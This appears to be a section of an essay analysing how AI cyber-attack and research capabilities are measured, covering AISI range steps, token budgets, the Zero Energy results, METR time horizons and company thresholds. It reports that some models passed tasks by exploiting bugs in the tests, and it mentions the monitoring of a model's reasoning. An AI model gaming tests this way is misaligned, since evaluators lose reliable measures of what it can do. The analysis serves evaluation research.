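Halving the failure rate per step, from 4.6% to 2.4%, would double the share of complete runs, so a steady gain in reliability could look like a jump. This explanation fits the averages but not the best runs. Under these assumptions, about a third of Opus 4.6's runs at the larger budget should have got past step 22, and the chance of none in ten doing so is under 2%. Some steps after that point were probably much harder than the earlier ones, and Mythos Preview sometimes got through them.

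This helps with attribution because it narrows the search to the skills that the later steps require. For example, a developer who wants to limit the capability by filtering training data would look first for material that teaches those skills. Neither a record of complete runs nor the average number of steps without the best run would have located the obstacle.

### Unequal steps in a fixed order

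Some steps take much longer than others, so the number of steps completed is an imperfect measure of progress. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 14 hours for the whole attack, including about 6 hours for the 22 steps completed in the best early run. These times are rough, since AISI has also published an estimate of 20 hours for the whole range. Using the 14-hour estimate, the first 22 steps take an average of about 16 minutes each and the last ten take 48. The run completed 69% of the steps, which account for only 43% of the human time. A training change that takes a model from step 5 to step 10 may therefore deserve less credit than one that takes it from step 25 to step 30.

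The order of the steps causes a different problem. AISI describes its ranges as sequential chains that begin once the attacker has access to the network. If a model stops at step 10, the result doesn't show whether it could do step 25. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI warned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the part of the range that simulates office computers.

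Testers could solve this by starting some runs further along the chain. If a model that started at step 20 still failed, the earlier steps could not have caused the failure. Hu and colleagues did much the same when they gave models correct answers to the earlier steps of a task.

A model that can do every step separately may still fail to connect them. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors. A developer, or a tester who sees only the total number of steps completed, could mistake such a failure for a lack of technical knowledge.

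### How many tokens the tester allows

Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. The larger budget therefore added about six steps, and replacing Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview at that budget added about as many. If one tester had given Opus 4.6 the smaller budget and another had given Mythos Preview the larger one, their results would have differed by about 12 steps, half of them due to the budget.

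A token budget is a kind of cut-off, because an attempt that would have succeeded with more tokens counts as a failure. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If a company had to act when the success rate reached 20%, it might have to act after testing this model with the larger budget but not after testing it with the smaller one.

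Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones. Suppose an older model succeeds 10% of the time with a small budget and 14% with a large one, while a newer model succeeds 15% and 40% of the time. The newer model leads by 5 points with the small budget and 26 with the large one. A pass rate at only one budget doesn't show that the newer training also improved the model's ability to keep working productively for longer.

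AISI could not separate the model's contribution from that of the scaffold, the software that runs the model's commands and manages its memory. Newer models gained more than older ones with the same kind of scaffold, so the model must matter, but a better scaffold might help newer models most. AISI says METR's results suggest that very large budgets may not help with all software tasks.

### Zero Energy

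In December 2026, AISI published results from its hardest range, Zero Energy. This network has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run and that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra 11 times out of 11, so the models differ in time and cost but not in pass rate. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for the newer model and 42.6 hours and $429 for the older one. Whatever OpenAI changed between the two made the newer model almost three times as fast at a task the older one could already do.

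Time to success gives no information about a model that never succeeds. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a detailed account of the test, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt but gives no measure of how far it got. It also repeats AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Sol would have the same record of failures whether it always stopped just short of the goal or made no progress.

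If only successes and failures are recorded, a model that succeeds in 12 of 12 attempts could have a true success rate as low as about 78%. If Sol had failed all 12 of its attempts, its true rate could have been as high as 22%. Assuming a bell curve with the same noise for both models, those rates are about 1.5 standard deviations apart. The real gap could be that small or much larger, and more runs with the same results would raise the lower limit but never set an upper one.

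Scores on narrower tests give some idea of what changed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success by broad skill:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Better evasion probably doesn't explain the jump on Zero Energy, because the evasion score hardly changed and the range had no security team watching for intruders. Vulnerability research is a more likely explanation. It improved most, and Thesis9 reports that AISI saw both Astra models do original security research, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Modest gains on single tasks can also make a large difference to a long attack, as with exact match on a long answer. Crediting vulnerability research is still a guess, because Irregular and AISI used different tests and two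 of the scores are at the ceiling.

The results depend on the test conditions as well as the model. A setup error gave the models more access than AISI had intended, so in effect they began with a foothold inside the network. If all three models had this access, it doesn't explain why Sol failed and the others succeeded. But these runs don't show whether the Astra models would have got in from outside. According to Thesis9, the next version of the range will test the two starting points separately. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than how they behave in public use.

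In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded in 41 to 100% of attempts on networks without active defenders. Their success rate fell to between 0 and 55% when the researchers added AI defenders. If a test record omits whether the network was defended, a reader could attribute a success entirely to the model's ability when it was partly due to the lack of defenders.

### A curve through passes and fails

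A time horizon turns right-or-wrong marks on many tasks into one graded number. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI system should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR runs a model about eight times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to the successes and failures against the logarithm of the human time. We can write the curve as

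P = 1 / (1 + (h/H)^b)

where h is the human time for a task, H is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If H is 8 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 89% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 2 hours.

Suppose a training change makes the model more reliable on shorter tasks and less successful on very long ones, so that b rises to 2 and H stays at 8 hours. The 80% horizon doubles to 4 hours, while the 50% horizon doesn't change. Both horizons come from the same answers, but a developer who tracks the 80% horizon will credit the training change with a large gain, while one who tracks the 50% horizon will see no effect.

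AISI uses an 80% horizon for its narrow cyber tasks and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Under those conditions, it estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. The estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any one model. AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks.

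Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the cyber trend predicted, but nobody could tell by how much. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, so these results set no firm upper limit on either model's ability. When AISI removed the token limit, success rates were so high that it could not calculate a horizon.

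When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, such as exploiting a bug in the test instead of doing the task. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, 15 of them by cheating. Its success rate is 60% if the tester accepts those passes, 45% if the tester counts them as failures, and 53% if the tester drops those tasks. A recorded pass could therefore reflect skill at the task or skill at defeating the test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that measurement is becoming more difficult.

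The human times are uncertain too. METR (2026) measured times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its current collection and relied on estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects every model equally mostly cancels out of a growth rate, but it still affects a claim that a particular model can do a day's work.

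### Growth without a cause

How hard it is for AI systems to achieve a tenfold increase in task length, measured by how long humans take, depends on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A training method that developers introduced while models were advancing through the easier range would seem unusually powerful.

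Even a perfect scale would not show what caused a capability to improve. Suppose the horizon doubles four times in two years. Larger pretraining runs might account for three of the doublings and reinforcement learning for one, or the reverse. If developers increased both over the same period, a plot of horizon against release date would look the same in either case. More data points would help only if some developers had increased one without the other and published the details.

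AISI rules out some explanations for its trend by keeping the scaffold simple and the token limit fixed, which prevents larger budgets from contributing. It starts the trend in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. That timing makes the reinforcement learning that produced those models a plausible cause, but developers changed other things at the same time.

The two versions of Mythos Preview come closest to a controlled comparison, because they are iterations of one model. AISI uses them to point out that capability can jump without a new release. The completion rate rose from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10, but AISI doesn't say what training took place between the versions, so outsiders can't tell which change, if any, caused the rise.

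### Thresholds in company frameworks

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it has either of two abilities. The first is finding and developing working attacks on previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. A Critical rating doesn't show which of these abilities a model has, and the two may come from different parts of its training. AISI said its Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models, and Thesis9 links those results to the second ability.

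OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, one threshold below GPT-6 Astra, while Irregular's scores rose between the two models by 6 points for one skill, 15 for another and 1 for the third. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. That may be compatible with AISI's result, since the two organisations tested different targets, but the comparison depends heavily on what "hardened" means. OpenAI also reports a score of 100% on the cyber benchmark ExploitBench. The score is graded, but at 100% it doesn't measure how far the model exceeds the test's level, and further improvement can't raise it.

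Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on whether automation causes a substantial part of a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes an assessment by METR (2026). Anthropic could review and edit this assessment before METR approved the final text. METR judged the model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results. It was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely.

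Neither judgement answers Anthropic's question. A model could speed up research a great deal while still being far from fully automating it, or it could be much better at checkable tasks without speeding up research much, because progress depends on something else. For a broader view, METR referred readers to a separate assessment based on much more internal information from Anthropic. To attribute a change in the pace of research to automation, an assessor needs information that test scores don't include, about staff, computing power and how people use the models.

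Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024, proposed early-warning tests that a model would pass before reaching one of these levels. A pass was therefore a reason to investigate rather than proof of the capability. The early warning gives the company time to prepare, but a model that has just passed and one far beyond the warning point get the same result.

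Graded results from real work can differ greatly from graded results on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A model could therefore be far above a threshold of one working day according to the extrapolation and far below it according to the internal figure. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation and part from real work being messier than test tasks, and a single number in hours doesn't separate the two.

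### The case for a yes or no

Companies still have to make binary decisions, such as whether to release a model or switch on a safeguard. OpenAI says it monitors everything GPT-6 Astra does, including its written reasoning, and runs an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. Somebody has to decide when such measures apply, because engineers can't tell from a 60% probability alone whether to apply them.

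A clear cut-off also makes a company easier to hold to account. If the company says in advance that it will hold a review when a model solves more than half of a set of problems, outsiders can check whether the review took place. A company that promises only to weigh all the evidence can find a reason to do nothing at almost any score. This is a serious argument for setting cut-offs before the results are in, especially when a delay would cost the company money.

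But that argument is about decisions, and a company can publish the graded results behind a decision without moving the cut-off. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 recorded a clear fail on the software test and showed how narrow it was. OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra with extra caution when it could say only that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability, so a company can also act firmly on a judgement it admits is uncertain.

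A graded record makes it easier for a developer to excuse a bad result. If its model scores just above the threshold, the developer can call the result marginal and ask for another test. A rule set before testing can address this, for example by requiring safeguards in marginal cases unless further tests clearly bring the estimate below the threshold. Hiding the score would only make it harder for outsiders to notice that the result was marginal.

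Security is a better reason for withholding some details, since a full log of a successful attack could help real attackers. Publishing a count of completed steps by broad skill is much less risky. An outsider could repeat most of the calculations in this section with the number of steps in each run, the token budget, the starting access and the state of the defences. To identify which training produced the capability, the outsider would also need the developer to describe what it changed between successive tested versions.
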